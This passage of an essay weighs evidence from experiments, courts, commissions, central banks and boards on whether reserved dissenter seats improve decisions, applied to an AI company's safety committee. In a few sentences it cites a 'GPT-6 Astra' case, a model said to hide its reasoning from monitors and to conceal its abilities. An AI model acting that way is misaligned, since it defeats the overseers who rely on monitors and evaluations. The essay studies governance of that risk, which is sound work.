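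Of the four versions, only the one that kept challenging the AI system made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The improvement was about 0.14 standard deviations, or roughly six percentage points for a group that is right two thirds of the time. The result only just passed the usual threshold for significance. Even if none of the four versions worked, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as one in five.

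The two versions that challenged the majority had no significant effect. This is discouraging, because people usually want a devil's advocate to challenge the majority. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments were not persuasive enough, or that attacks on people's own opinions made them less willing to talk. Some participants also grew tired of the model's repeated points.

A safety committee might still want to challenge a machine's verdict, as the fifth member did when she questioned the monitors in the GPT-6 Astra example. That resembles the version of the devil's advocate that helped. But the researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous crimes out of their AI system's training data, and the system was usually wrong about them. The devil's advocate mostly helped with the other defendants and did not reliably help with these. It had access to the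 system's predictions but not to information about what was missing from the training data, so it could not tell which predictions most needed challenging. The monitors may likewise not have been built to handle a model that has learned to hide its reasoning.

Groups using the version of the tool that helped had the longest discussions and the highest accuracy, but their members rated their own performance lowest and thought less of the information their teammates provided. If members of a review body reacted the same way, they might ask the company to remove the tool even though it was helping them.

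*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger improvement with a newer model. In the study, 138 groups of three strangers chose the best of three candidates for a faculty job by text chat, with the relevant facts divided among the members. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and stepped in when it judged this would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for an alternative when people seemed to be agreeing too fast. It was not given the candidates' ratings. All three members chose the right candidate in 26 of 46 groups (57%) when the model addressed the whole group, in 26 of 46 when it wrote to each member privately, and in 15 of 46 (33%) without the model.

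The devil's advocate may have contributed little to the groups' success. Most participants saw it, but nearly all of them also received summaries, and the experiment could not separate their effects. Also, a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate were more than four times as high with the model's help. Some groups may therefore have succeeded because the model helped them agree, not because it helped them find the right answer. Groups that heard from the model publicly did reveal more of the facts that only one member knew about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

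Strangers in a chat room also have no boss to answer to. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in Korea into groups of four, with three playing seniors and one playing a junior. The seniors had reasons to prefer a cautious option, the junior had reasons to prefer a bold one, and the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o raised counterarguments of its own. In the other half, the junior could also send it objections privately, which it rephrased and posted as its own so that the seniors would not know the junior had disagreed.

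Groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80% of the time. Juniors were more satisfied when the model raised its own counterarguments, and one said she no longer felt like the only person who stood out. But juniors who could pass objections to the model felt less safe speaking up than they had without AI (3.2 compared with 4.3 on a seven-point scale). They had expected the model to give their opinions more weight, then saw the seniors dismiss those opinions. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

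Only 12 juniors used each version, and the task had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the groups decided well. It still suggests that a chatbot could do harm if it is the only way for a company's engineers to send their worries to a committee, because the committee may ignore a warning that it would have taken seriously from a named engineer. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which seems to cover some of the same groups, adds the hypothesis that moderate challenge improves decisions but too much overloads people.

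People sometimes take a machine's advice seriously. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes an experiment on moral decisions in which participants conformed more to an AI that explained its reasoning than to one that gave only a verdict. The explained advice influenced them about as much as other people did. Participants who heard from other people often said one thing aloud and wrote another on their private forms, but those who heard from an AI rarely did. An AI critic that gives reasons may therefore change fewer votes through embarrassment than a human critic would, which would be an advantage on a committee.

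Today's models argue far better than GPT-3.5 did, so Chiang and colleagues' results probably understate what such a tool could now contribute. But better arguments would not solve the problem Lee and colleagues found, because the seniors ignored the AI because it was an AI. Better arguments also would not give the tool a committee member's powers. A member of OpenAI's committee can vote to halt a release, question the safety teams about something missing from a briefing, and resign in public if nobody listens. A company decides what a tool sees and what instructions it follows, and can switch it off.

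An AI company would also be tempted to use its own model to argue against that model's release, but a committee could hardly rely on the model to make the best case if it can hide its abilities, as GPT-6 Astra could. Using another developer's model would reduce that problem, but the company would have to share confidential test results with a competitor or run an open model on its own computers.

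A tool is better suited to helping the person in the seat. It could check a long safety report for gaps before the meeting, or draft the strongest case against release for her to verify and improve. The other members might gain more from writing that case themselves. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Ilaria Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm whose staff must spend several days writing a memo against each investment they have decided to make, and then defend the memo under questioning. Nemeth considers this about as close as a group can get to authentic dissent without a dissenter, because the writers start to take the disadvantages seriously. They would miss that if a language model wrote the memo.

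## What do mixed panels of judges, regulators and rate-setters show?

Judges, regulators and central bankers make decisions with real consequences and work with the same colleagues for years, so they resemble an AI company's committee more closely than students choosing a pilot do. A single judge from the other political party often changes how two colleagues vote, but it is much harder to show that the decisions get better.

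### Judges drawn by lot

In the US federal courts of appeals, which rank just below the Supreme Court, three judges drawn largely at random from the court's members hear most cases. Some panels have three judges appointed by presidents of the same party, while others have two from one party and one from the other. Chance decides which panel gets which case, so a consistent difference between the rulings of the two kinds of panel probably comes from the judges. Companies, by contrast, choose their directors, so a board with a dissenter may differ from other boards in many other ways.

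In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), Cross and Tiller asked whether a lone judge from the other party makes her colleagues follow the law when they would rather not. They studied cases from 1991 to 1995 in which the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, cited *Chevron*, the 1984 Supreme Court decision that required judges to accept a government agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. A conservative panel therefore had to accept some policies it thought too liberal, and vice versa. The table shows how often panels deferred to the agency.

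| Panel | Agency's policy suited the majority's politics | Agency's policy did not suit them |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges from one party | 71% (10 of 14) | 33% (7 of 21) |
| Two from one party, one from the other | 84% (37 of 44) | 62% (47 of 76) |

When deference suited the majority, the lone judge made no reliable difference. When it didn't, panels with a lone judge deferred almost twice as often as panels without one. That difference was statistically significant, although the 33% comes from only 21 cases.

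Deference is an imperfect measure of whether judges obeyed *Chevron*. A court could still reject an agency's interpretation if the law was clear or the interpretation was unreasonable, so some refusals to defer were presumably correct, and Cross and Tiller could not tell which. Their evidence is that judges deferred much more often to policies they liked, which should not have happened if they were sincerely applying the rule.

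### Why two judges listen to one

Cross and Tiller call the lone judge a whistleblower. Her colleagues can outvote her, but if they bend the law to get the result they want, she can publish a dissent that explains how. The Supreme Court or Congress may then reverse the decision, so the majority may prefer to follow the law in the first place.

This threat depends on her credibility. A judge who disagrees with her colleagues about almost everything would dissent whether or not they had broken a rule, so a higher court learns little from her dissent and more from that of a judge who usually sides with them. The same reasoning applies to the critic in the last section who objected to most models, safe or unsafe.

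Fear of reversal is only part of the explanation. The Supreme Court reviews few appeals court decisions, and most of its members in those years were Republican appointees, so Republican panels had little reason to expect it to reverse a conservative ruling. Yet they often deferred to liberal agency policies. Cross and Tiller therefore suspect that much of the effect comes from discussion within the panel. Judges may favour their own side without noticing, and when a colleague points this out, they can no longer justify the ruling to themselves.

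Pauline Kim, a law professor, offered another explanation, that judges anticipate what the full appeals court would do if it reheard the case. Linkous and Tiller, in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*, reply that she overlooks how legal rules constrain a majority. The dispute matters for AI companies because they could reproduce a good internal discussion much more easily than they could reproduce a higher court.

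### Like-minded judges go further

Sunstein, Ellman and Schkade (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, studied a wider range of politically contested cases, including disputes about discrimination, campaign finance and environmental regulation. The share of liberal rulings depended on the whole panel:

| Appointees on the panel | Liberal rulings |
|---|---|
| Three Democratic | 61% |
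| Two Democratic, one Republican | 50% |
| One Democratic, two Republican | 39% |
| Three Republican | 34% |

Replacing one judge on a panel of three Democratic appointees with a Republican appointee lowered the share of liberal rulings by 11 percentage points. The two remaining Democrats could still outvote the Republican, so the change would seldom have affected a ruling if judges simply voted their own opinions. Judges vote more predictably for their side when both colleagues belong to it, a pattern the researchers call ideological amplification. They relate it to group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another.

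A judge who sits with two from the other party, in turn, tends to vote more like them. In several areas of law, Democratic appointees who sat with two Republicans voted conservatively as often as Republican appointees who sat with two Democrats. We can't tell from the votes whether the lone judge was persuaded, wanted to avoid a quarrel or traded her vote for milder wording in the opinion. A company that gives a critic one seat should expect her and her colleagues to influence each other's votes.

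Sunstein and colleagues also found that the party of the president who appointed a judge did not predict votes in criminal appeals, or in two other areas where they had expected partisan differences. It did predict votes in abortion and death penalty cases, but there the other judges on the panel made no difference, apparently because judges voted on firm convictions. On an AI committee, a disagreement about whether a monitor works may be open to argument, as disputes over environmental rules are. But members' views on whether anyone should build superintelligent AI may be as firm as judges' views on the death penalty, in which case a dissenter would add her own vote but change few others.

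In a 2010 study, Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin compared similar cases in 13 areas of law to see whether women judges voted differently from men, and whether men voted differently when a woman sat with them. They found consistent effects only in sex discrimination cases. In those cases, men were about 10 percentage points less likely than women to rule for the person alleging discrimination, but significantly more likely to do so when a woman was on the panel.

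The three researchers think information is the most likely explanation. Women may know more about discrimination at work, and their male colleagues may defer to that knowledge. If women had influenced men simply by being different, the effect should have appeared in other kinds of case too. This favours choosing a dissenter who knows something relevant to the decision, such as how models evade monitoring, over one who merely differs from the other members.

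### Did the decisions improve?

All of these researchers measured votes, and a changed vote may be a mistake. Nobody can mark a liberal ruling as correct the way Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could mark the choice of pilot. The male judges in Boyd and her colleagues' study may have recognised discrimination they would otherwise have missed, or they may have gone along with a colleague who was wrong.

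Cross and Tiller come closest to measuring quality, because lower courts are supposed to follow Supreme Court rulings. But following a ruling improves decisions only if the ruling is sound. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, and a critic of that doctrine could say that the lone judges had spent years making their colleagues defer too much to agencies.

The figures from Sunstein and colleagues do suggest that requiring every panel to include appointees of both parties would reduce noise, because rulings would depend less on the luck of which judges hear a case. Across the four kinds of panel, the share of liberal rulings ranges from 34% to 61%, a gap of 27 points. With only mixed panels, it would range from 39% to 50%, a gap of 11 points. On a large court with equal numbers of appointees from each party, the average would stay at about 45% either way. The reduction in noise would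 be an improvement even if nobody knew the right share of liberal rulings.

Tiller and Cross (1999), in *A modest proposal for improving American justice*, recommended that no more than two of the three judges on a panel be appointees of the same party's presidents. They argued that a minority judge would restrain the majority and make the courts more credible. Patricia Wald, a judge on the court they had studied, objected in *A Response to Tiller and Cross* (1999).

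A rule requiring mixed panels would have changed few decisions, because random selection already mixed most of the panels. In the 1998 study, one-party panels heard 35 of the 155 cases, and the agency's policy went against the panel's politics in only 21 of those. If those panels had deferred to the agency 62% of the time instead of 33%, they would have decided about 6 more cases in its favour, or 4% of the total. A rule could make more difference at an AI company, where the majority chooses its colleagues and can pick like-minded people every time.

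A rule requiring mixed panels might also make judges more partisan. Legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Thomas Miles suggested that judges selected by party might see themselves more as party members. The judges in these studies sat with judges from the other party by chance, and nobody had told them to represent a party. In Nemeth's experiments, dissent lost much of its effect when someone was assigned to dissent, so the results from randomly mixed panels may overstate the effect of a guaranteed seat.

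### Seats for the other party

Many US government commissions have for decades had a limit on how many members may belong to one party. Congress usually sets the limit at a bare majority, such as three of five. The remaining seats resemble seats reserved for people with particular views, but eligibility depends on a person's party rather than his or her opinions.

A president could therefore look for a member of the other party who agreed with him. According to a 1976 report for a Senate committee, presidents of both parties had not been choosing "'bona fide, honest-to-God' members" of the opposition. Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, tested whether that was still true. They identified 578 people whom six presidents appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014, and estimated their politics from their campaign donations.

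Partisan balance requirements had at most a modest effect until the early 1990s. Jimmy Carter often chose moderate Republicans, while Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush often chose centrist or conservative Democrats. From Bill Clinton's presidency onward, the members from the other party did disagree with the president. In *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)*, Feinstein and Hemel say they think this happened mainly because the parties had sorted themselves by ideology, leaving few qualified liberal Republicans or conservative Democrats to choose from. Pressure from the Senate seems to have mattered less, since presidents chose members equally far from their own views whether or not their party controlled it. Feinstein and Hemel also describe how even Donald Trump, in his first term, nominated a lawyer who worked for Senate Democrats to the Federal Energy Regulatory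 Commission.

A rule about affiliation thus produces dissent only if people with that affiliation tend to disagree with the majority. OpenAI requires two directors of its foundation to stay off the company's board, but such directors don't tend to disagree with the majority, much as those who met the party requirement didn't in Carter's time.

*Brief of Amici Curiae Professors Brian D. Feinstein and Daniel J. Hemel* (2020) warned that politicians can also evade the requirement by filling the remaining seats with nominal independents. Under George W. Bush, for example, Republicans on the Commission on Civil Rights re-registered as independents, which made room for more Republicans. To prevent this on its most important courts, Delaware's constitution reserved the remaining seats for the other major party.

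Feinstein and Hemel wrote in 2018 that the effect of mixed membership on commissions' decisions was still unknown. They did not study whether mixed commissions decide better, but suggested checking whether courts overturn them less often. They wrote that a member from the other party might have little effect because she might feel loyal to the president who appointed her, or the majority might keep information from her. But commissioners can usually hire their own staff, who can examine the chair's proposals and draft alternatives.

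Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of the energy commission, writes in Notice & Comment's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter for the Integrity of Future Federal Commission* that the Environmental Protection Agency, which has a single head, loses in court much more often than his old commission did. He attributes the difference to the commission's habit of deciding on the merits. But the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of minority seats, because the two agencies regulate different industries under different laws, and a commission has several experts as well as two parties.

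### When the president can fire the dissenter

In March 2025, President Trump fired the two Democrats on the five-member Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. By law, he could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled that this protection was unconstitutional. They reasoned that commissioners must answer to the president because the commission exercises executive power, and they overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld the protection.

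The justices did not strike down the limit on members from one party. Cooley's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies* explains that the power to fire a commissioner is a separate question from the rules about whom a president may appoint, although some lawyers think the party limits are now vulnerable too. But the limits only stop a president from appointing too many members of his own party. They have never required him to appoint anyone from the opposition, so he can comply by leaving seats empty. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the White House had already said it would not appoint Democrats to such commissions. According to Notice & Comment, a single member had run the five-seat Commodity Futures Trading Commission for more than a year.

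So the seats still exist in law, but a president can probably keep dissenters off most of these commissions. The main exception is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the justices upheld the Fed governors' removal protection on the same day. It also describes how Congress could still help minority members elsewhere, by requiring more votes for a commission to act. If a commission of three Republicans and two Democrats needed four votes, the majority would have to win over at least one Democrat, and a president who fired both Democrats would leave it unable to act. The rule would also make the commission slower and easier to block.

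The ruling concerns the US Constitution and doesn't bind a private company, but it shows that a rule about who may hold a seat gives a dissenter little protection if the majority can dismiss her or leave the seat vacant. OpenAI's agreements with the two states at least included a deadline for filling the additional seat.

### Outsiders at the Bank of England

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the UK's main interest rate, has nine members. Five are senior Bank officials. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the government's finance minister, appoints the other four from outside the Bank for three-year terms. These four are independence-based seats, and the Bank's leaders do not choose who fills them. Each member has one vote, and the Bank publishes how everyone voted. The governor votes last by custom and can be outvoted.

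Economists who studied the committee's early record, including Petra Gerlach-Kristen, found that external members dissented more often than the officials and usually wanted lower rates. The external members may have noticed different things about the economy, but their dissents would not give the committee new information if they only worried more about unemployment and less about inflation.

In 2008, Timothy Besley, Neil Meads and Paolo Surico estimated how individual members' votes responded to the Bank's forecasts of inflation and output. They found that individuals responded differently, but saw little sign that members from outside the Bank, as a group, responded differently from insiders.

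In 2014, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Carlos Velasco tried to separate the effects of information and preferences on members' votes. In their statistical model, each member has a fixed leaning towards high or low rates and also forms a private assessment of the economy at each meeting. A fixed leaning makes a member vote consistently higher or lower than colleagues, while private assessments make the disagreements shift between meetings. They concluded that private assessments strongly influenced votes, so members were contributing information as well as preferences. But the insiders' assessments were more precise than the outsiders'.

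Less precise judgments can still help a committee if their errors differ, as the earlier examples based on Condorcet's theorem showed. Hansen and his colleagues calculated that committees gain from combining members' assessments, but that the gains from adding members fall quickly beyond five, which is probably the size of OpenAI's committee. These estimates depend on a model that infers precision from voting patterns. The economists did not check whether each vote led to better inflation or employment.

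Gerlach-Kristen also found that minority votes helped predict later changes in the interest rate. When some members voted for a cut, the committee was more likely to cut at a later meeting. Dissenters may have recognised changes in the economy early or persuaded their colleagues over time, and either would be a reason to publish dissents.

The August 2008 vote shows both the value and the difficulty of listening to outsiders. Seven members voted to keep the rate at 5%. David Blanchflower, an external member who had been warning of a recession for months, voted to lower it. Besley, also an external member, voted to raise it because of inflation. Two months later, as the banking crisis worsened, the committee began cutting the rate, which reached 0.5% by March 2009. Blanchflower had been right about the direction, but he had not convinced his colleagues in time, and in August they had no simple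 way to tell which dissenter to believe. The committee could correct its mistake by cutting rates quickly, but a company cannot always recall an AI model, particularly if it has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

In 1999 the external members complained that they lacked the research support available to the officials, and the Bank then gave them economists of their own. An AI committee's outside members would need their own technical staff for the same reason.

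### What an AI committee lacks

An AI review body resembles these institutions in some important ways. In each, a few people with relevant knowledge meet repeatedly, argue about uncertain evidence and often decide by majority. Blanchflower's position in 2008 was similar to that of a committee member who thinks a model is more dangerous than its test results suggest.

But the Bank's outsiders work under conditions that make dissent useful. They vote at regular meetings, and inflation and unemployment figures later show roughly how the economy developed. Publication lets everyone see who warned of what, so members can build a reputation. OpenAI's committee works in private and may never learn whether it was right, so a dissenter there could be right for years without gaining credibility.

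Appeal judges also share a written standard. A lone judge can point to a Supreme Court ruling and ask her colleagues how they reconcile their decision with it. A member of OpenAI's committee can do something similar if executives want to release a model that fails the company's own thresholds. The objection to GPT-6 Astra would be harder to press, because the fifth member thought the measurements themselves might be misleading. The evidence from courts suggests that a dissenter can make a majority follow its rules, but it is much less informative about whether she can convince the majority that the rules are inadequate.

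Above all, an AI committee has no equivalent of a higher court above it. If OpenAI's committee approves a dangerous model by three votes to two, the losing members have no established way to appeal the decision before release. They could resign or speak to the press, but either could end their influence over the company's next decision, whereas a judge can publish a dissent and continue to sit with the same colleagues.

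A closer parallel exists inside OpenAI, between its Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee above it. If a member of the advisory group could send a minority report directly to the committee, executives and the rest of the group would have to consider how their reasoning would look to people who could stop the release. OpenAI has not said whether dissenting views in the group reach the committee.

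## Do reserved outsider seats work on research committees and company boards?

In December 1978 the US government added 14 members to the committee that wrote the safety rules for genetic engineering, and six of them were not biologists. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, on experiments that join DNA from different organisms. The RAC is probably the closest precedent for an AI company's safety committee. Its members had to judge a new technology whose dangers nobody could yet measure, while many of the scientists who understood it best were impatient to use it.

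### The committee on recombinant DNA

Biologists themselves had raised the alarm. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and recommended that the precautions for each experiment match its suspected danger. The RAC turned their report into guidelines, which the NIH imposed on the researchers it funded from June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine, Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, later ordered the NIH to bring non-scientists onto the committee. His office also replaced the NIH's director in choosing members, so the agency could not pick laymen who agreed with it. Paul Berg, the biochemist who had organised Asilomar, protested that laymen would not understand the science.

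A panel in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already given some reason to doubt that. In July 1976 the city council suspended all such experiments for six months and appointed nine citizens to assess the local risks. *A Controversy On Tape* describes how they cross-examined experts on both sides for five months. They then recommended letting the research proceed with extra precautions. One of them, the philosopher of science Sheldon Krimsky, later joined the RAC. But the panel had five months for a single question, whereas OpenAI made two release decisions within one month, releasing GPT-6 Astra and deciding against releasing its successor.

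*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists three rounds of relaxation after the new members arrived, contrary to Berg's fear that they would keep harmless research under strict rules. The first, in January 1980, lowered the precautions for some experiments with a laboratory strain of the bacterium E. coli that about 80% of studies used. By July 1981 the committee had voted to exempt research with that strain from the rules. Johnson does not record how individual members voted, so some of the public members may have objected and been outvoted.

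The committee did stop short of what some scientists wanted. In April 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. In February 1982 the members voted 17 to 3 for a rival version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Even if six of the 17 votes came from non-biologists, the rival version would have passed 11 to 3 without them. The outsiders could have changed the result only through their arguments, or because the scientists voted differently in front of them.

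In the foreword to a memoir by Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters wrote that the enlarged RAC "came to be seen as broadly representative" of public opinion, and that Asilomar and the RAC together delayed research by two or three years at most. He attributed much of the early delay to the lack of a clear procedure for revising the guidelines, which dated from 1976, when nearly all the members were scientists. Walters was assessing a committee on which he had served three terms, but the dates support him, since the rules loosened fastest after the outsiders joined.

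According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe by 1982. If a technology turns out to be safe, dissenters have no unsafe experiments to stop. The RAC's history is therefore evidence that outsiders need not cause many false alarms, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they would notice a danger that the biologists had overlooked, which is the more important question for AI.

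### When a majority was not enough

The RAC only gave advice, but a minority of its members could have considerable power because the officials above it disliked divided recommendations. In 1984 the members voted 9 to 5, with 4 abstentions, to relax the precautions for an experiment that its supporters considered vital to a vaccine against dysentery. Budiansky (1984) reported that the official who received the committee's recommendations generally did not accept those made on split votes.

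Something similar happened four years later, when researchers first asked to put a foreign gene into a patient. A majority of the committee approved, but in October 1988 the NIH's director, James Wyngaarden, ruled that a split vote was not enough for such a step. The researchers supplied more data, and in December the committee approved the trial 13 to 0, with one abstention. In *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, one of the researchers recalls finding the demand for unanimity strange, since he could almost never get his own group to agree on anything contentious.

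The dissenters thus obtained more evidence by delaying the trial about seven weeks, which seems a small delay for the first experiment of its kind. A lawsuit by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, who did not sit on the committee, then delayed it by several more months. We can't tell from the second vote whether the dissenters were persuaded by the data or tired of holding everyone up. Neither account identifies the dissenters as public members or scientists, so both cases are better evidence for taking split votes seriously than for reserving seats.

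The outsiders do not seem to have objected to everything. The Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported that the RAC voted 22 to 0 against a blanket ban on research that transfers genes into mammals. But the outsiders' seats depended on the committee's survival. In July 1996, NIH proposed abolishing the RAC, which then had 25 members, and appointing a group of 6 to 10 instead, according to its *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996). The Food and Drug Administration would have taken over the RAC's role in approving human gene transfer, and Walters points out that the agency reviews applications in private.

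### Outsiders on research review boards

Before US researchers can experiment on people with federal money, an institutional review board usually has to approve the study. A federal rule, 45 CFR 46.107, requires each board to have at least five members. One must have mainly non-scientific concerns, and one must have no other tie to the institution, though the same person can meet both requirements. The board decides by a majority of the members present, so the other members can outvote the non-scientist. The board cannot review a study at a meeting unless a non-scientist attends, but it does not need an unaffiliated member there.

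Similar rules apply to the biosafety committees that oversee genetic engineering at each institution. The 2024 edition of the NIH guidelines requires at least five members, two of whom must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community. Johnson records a 1981 suggestion to drop the detailed rules about who sits on these committees, but the requirement for outsiders remained. In June 2025 the NIH began requiring institutions to publish the committees' minutes, so an outsider's objection now has some chance of reaching the community she represents.

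Studies of review boards offer more evidence on how outsiders feel than on what they change. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that the 28 non-scientists on the NIH's own 14 boards said they contributed actively and that the others listened. At academic health centres, however, non-scientists and unaffiliated members felt ill prepared and not respected. The same rule created both groups' seats. The results may differ because the researchers asked different questions, but how an institution treats its outsiders probably matters too.

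Most of the NIH's non-scientists thought their main job was to review the consent documents, which explain a study to the people who might take part. Boards as a whole give these documents a lot of attention. Charles Lidz and his colleagues followed 104 reviews by 20 boards at ten large medical institutions. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports their finding that boards asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases. But in half of the reviews nobody compared the study's risks with its benefits. Where a study carried more than minimal risk, 21% of the reviews did not cover ways to reduce it.

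A board can therefore meet the membership rule and still skip the comparison its decision should be based on. Lay members may deserve some credit for the attention to consent documents, since they can judge as well as anyone whether a patient would understand one. But scientists read the documents too, and figures for whole boards can't separate the two groups' contributions. Similarly, a lay member of an AI committee might improve the public summary of a safety report without anyone on the committee asking whether the monitors work.

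Institutions also have some freedom to decide who counts as an outsider. In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) describes joining the board at Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, to represent the public. He was a retired research scientist who had served on such boards for 25 years and had spent time at Ochsner himself, and he joined after talking to his doctor, who headed the board. Butcher could no doubt question a study's design much better than most lay members, but he had spent his career among the kind of people whose work he was reviewing. Paul Christiano's seat at OpenAI, where he once led alignment research, involves the same compromise between knowledge and independence.

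### Workers on company boards

Researchers need similar organisations with and without a reserved seat to measure its effect. Almost every review board has an outsider, so researchers have little to compare. Company boards offer a better test, because some governments have changed the rules for one group of companies but not another.

German workers elect part of the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors a company's executives. They fill a third of the seats in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half in larger ones, where the shareholders have a tie-breaking vote. The one-third rule also covered smaller stock corporations until 1994, when a reform exempted those that incorporated after 10 August but kept the rule for older ones.

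In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared companies from just before and just after that date. They also checked the results against limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. Worker directors had no detectable effect on the workers' share of revenue or on wages, even in companies that could set pay flexibly. Jäger and Schoefer (2026) review this research in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* and say that it rules out a wage effect of more than about 4%. For comparison, American union members typically earn 10% to 20% more than similar non-union workers.

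The seats didn't do the damage that some economists had predicted either. In 1979 Michael Jensen and William Meckling warned that workers with power over a company would consume its assets and make it hard to raise capital. The German companies with worker directors had, if anything, slightly more capital per worker. This is somewhat reassuring for supporters of guaranteed seats on AI committees, since opponents often expect outsiders to paralyse a company, but harmless seats may also have very little effect.

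Finland's law gave workers less power but appears to have had larger effects. From 1991, workers in companies with at least 150 employees had a right to representation and could negotiate its form with the company. If they could not agree, workers received 20% of the seats on a board or management group chosen by the company. Most companies put the representatives on the management group, where almost none could vote.

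*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies above and below 150 employees, before and after the law took effect. Labour productivity rose about 7% more in companies the law covered, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. Workers in those companies were about 14% less likely to lose their jobs involuntarily, and about as likely as before to leave for another employer.

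The representatives did not think they had much power. In 2020 Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 of them, and fewer than 5% believed they could influence strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment. One said in an interview, "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided." They described their job as carrying information between managers and staff. That could explain higher productivity, because managers would hear about problems sooner. It could also explain the fall in layoffs, because workers who know a company is in trouble can discuss other ways to save money.

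The Finnish and German results are not enough to conclude that a voice works better than a vote. Finland fell into a deep recession as its law took effect, and representatives may achieve more when layoffs are on the agenda. The results also differ less than they seem to. Harju and colleagues estimated that Finnish wages rose by about 2.4%, which is small enough to be compatible with the German evidence. Across 14 European countries, ten major reforms of this kind had no significant effect on growth in wages or productivity, but those estimates are imprecise.

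Jäger and Schoefer give three reasons why worker directors tend to have small effects. Shareholders can nearly always outvote them. Many European employers already consult their staff informally, so a formal seat adds little. Unions and labour laws may also already deal with the problems worker directors would raise. The second reason could apply to AI companies too, in which case a seat for employees would matter most where engineers don't already argue freely with executives.

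### Directors for minority shareholders

Worker directors may share management's view of a decision as long as it protects jobs. Italian law reserves seats for people with more reason to distrust whoever controls the company. Since 2005, shareholders who together own enough of a listed company, usually 1% or 2%, have been able to propose a list of candidates for the board. The list with the most votes takes most of the seats, but at least one director has to come from the runner-up list. The law disqualifies a runner-up list with links to the winner, which stops a controlling shareholder from using a second list to take that seat too.

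At the end of 2025, about 70% of Italian listed companies had at least one minority director, up from 66.5% a year earlier, according to Consob's *Fewer women in top positions at listed companies* (2026). The rest presumably had no rival list, which is needed to fill the seat. Boards had 9.7 members on average, and the largest shareholder owned 48.7% of the average company, so minority directors are usually far from a majority.

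Independent directors at Italian companies seldom break with the board in public. In *Dissenting Directors*, Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo (2016) searched company filings and the financial press from 2003 to early 2016 for independent directors in open conflict with their boards. They found 54 instances at 26 companies, or about four a year across the whole stock market. Of these, 26 were resignations, 23 were votes against a decision and 5 were abstentions. Italian companies don't have to publish how directors vote, so the count misses quieter disagreements.

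Minority shareholders had appointed 42.5% of the directors who openly dissented from their boards, but only 5.4% of a comparison group of independent directors, most of whom had resigned for reasons such as health or lack of time. Directors who leave without a dispute may not be typical of those who stay, and the figures do not measure what share of minority-appointed directors ever dissent. Still, who appointed a director seems to predict open dissent better than age, sex or education, which made no detectable difference.

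Marchetti and colleagues also describe research by Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna on China, where the chair usually picks a company's independent directors from his own social circle. Directors with social ties to the chair dissented less, and directors dissented more after the chair who appointed them had left. OpenAI could have a similar problem because its foundation's board chooses its own members, and a director who meets every formal test of independence can still be reluctant to oppose the people who invited him.

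The Italian directors mainly guarded against abuse by the people in control, and seldom opposed the board over ordinary business judgment. Ten of the 23 votes against concerned deals with related parties, such as a sale to another company that the controlling shareholder owns. Only 3 of the 54 instances concerned investments, mergers or restructuring. Members like these could help an AI committee if executives were rushing out a model to raise money, but would help less if everybody had honestly misread a monitoring report.

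The effect of the dissent is harder to judge. Share prices rose by 2.7% relative to the market when directors resigned in protest. They fell by 0.7% when directors voted against the majority, and by 1% when the dissenters were minority appointees. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that investors trusted those appointees and took a lost vote as a sign of a bad decision. But they analysed only 19 resignations and 19 contested votes, and other news may have moved the prices. Investors can also be wrong about which side had the better argument.

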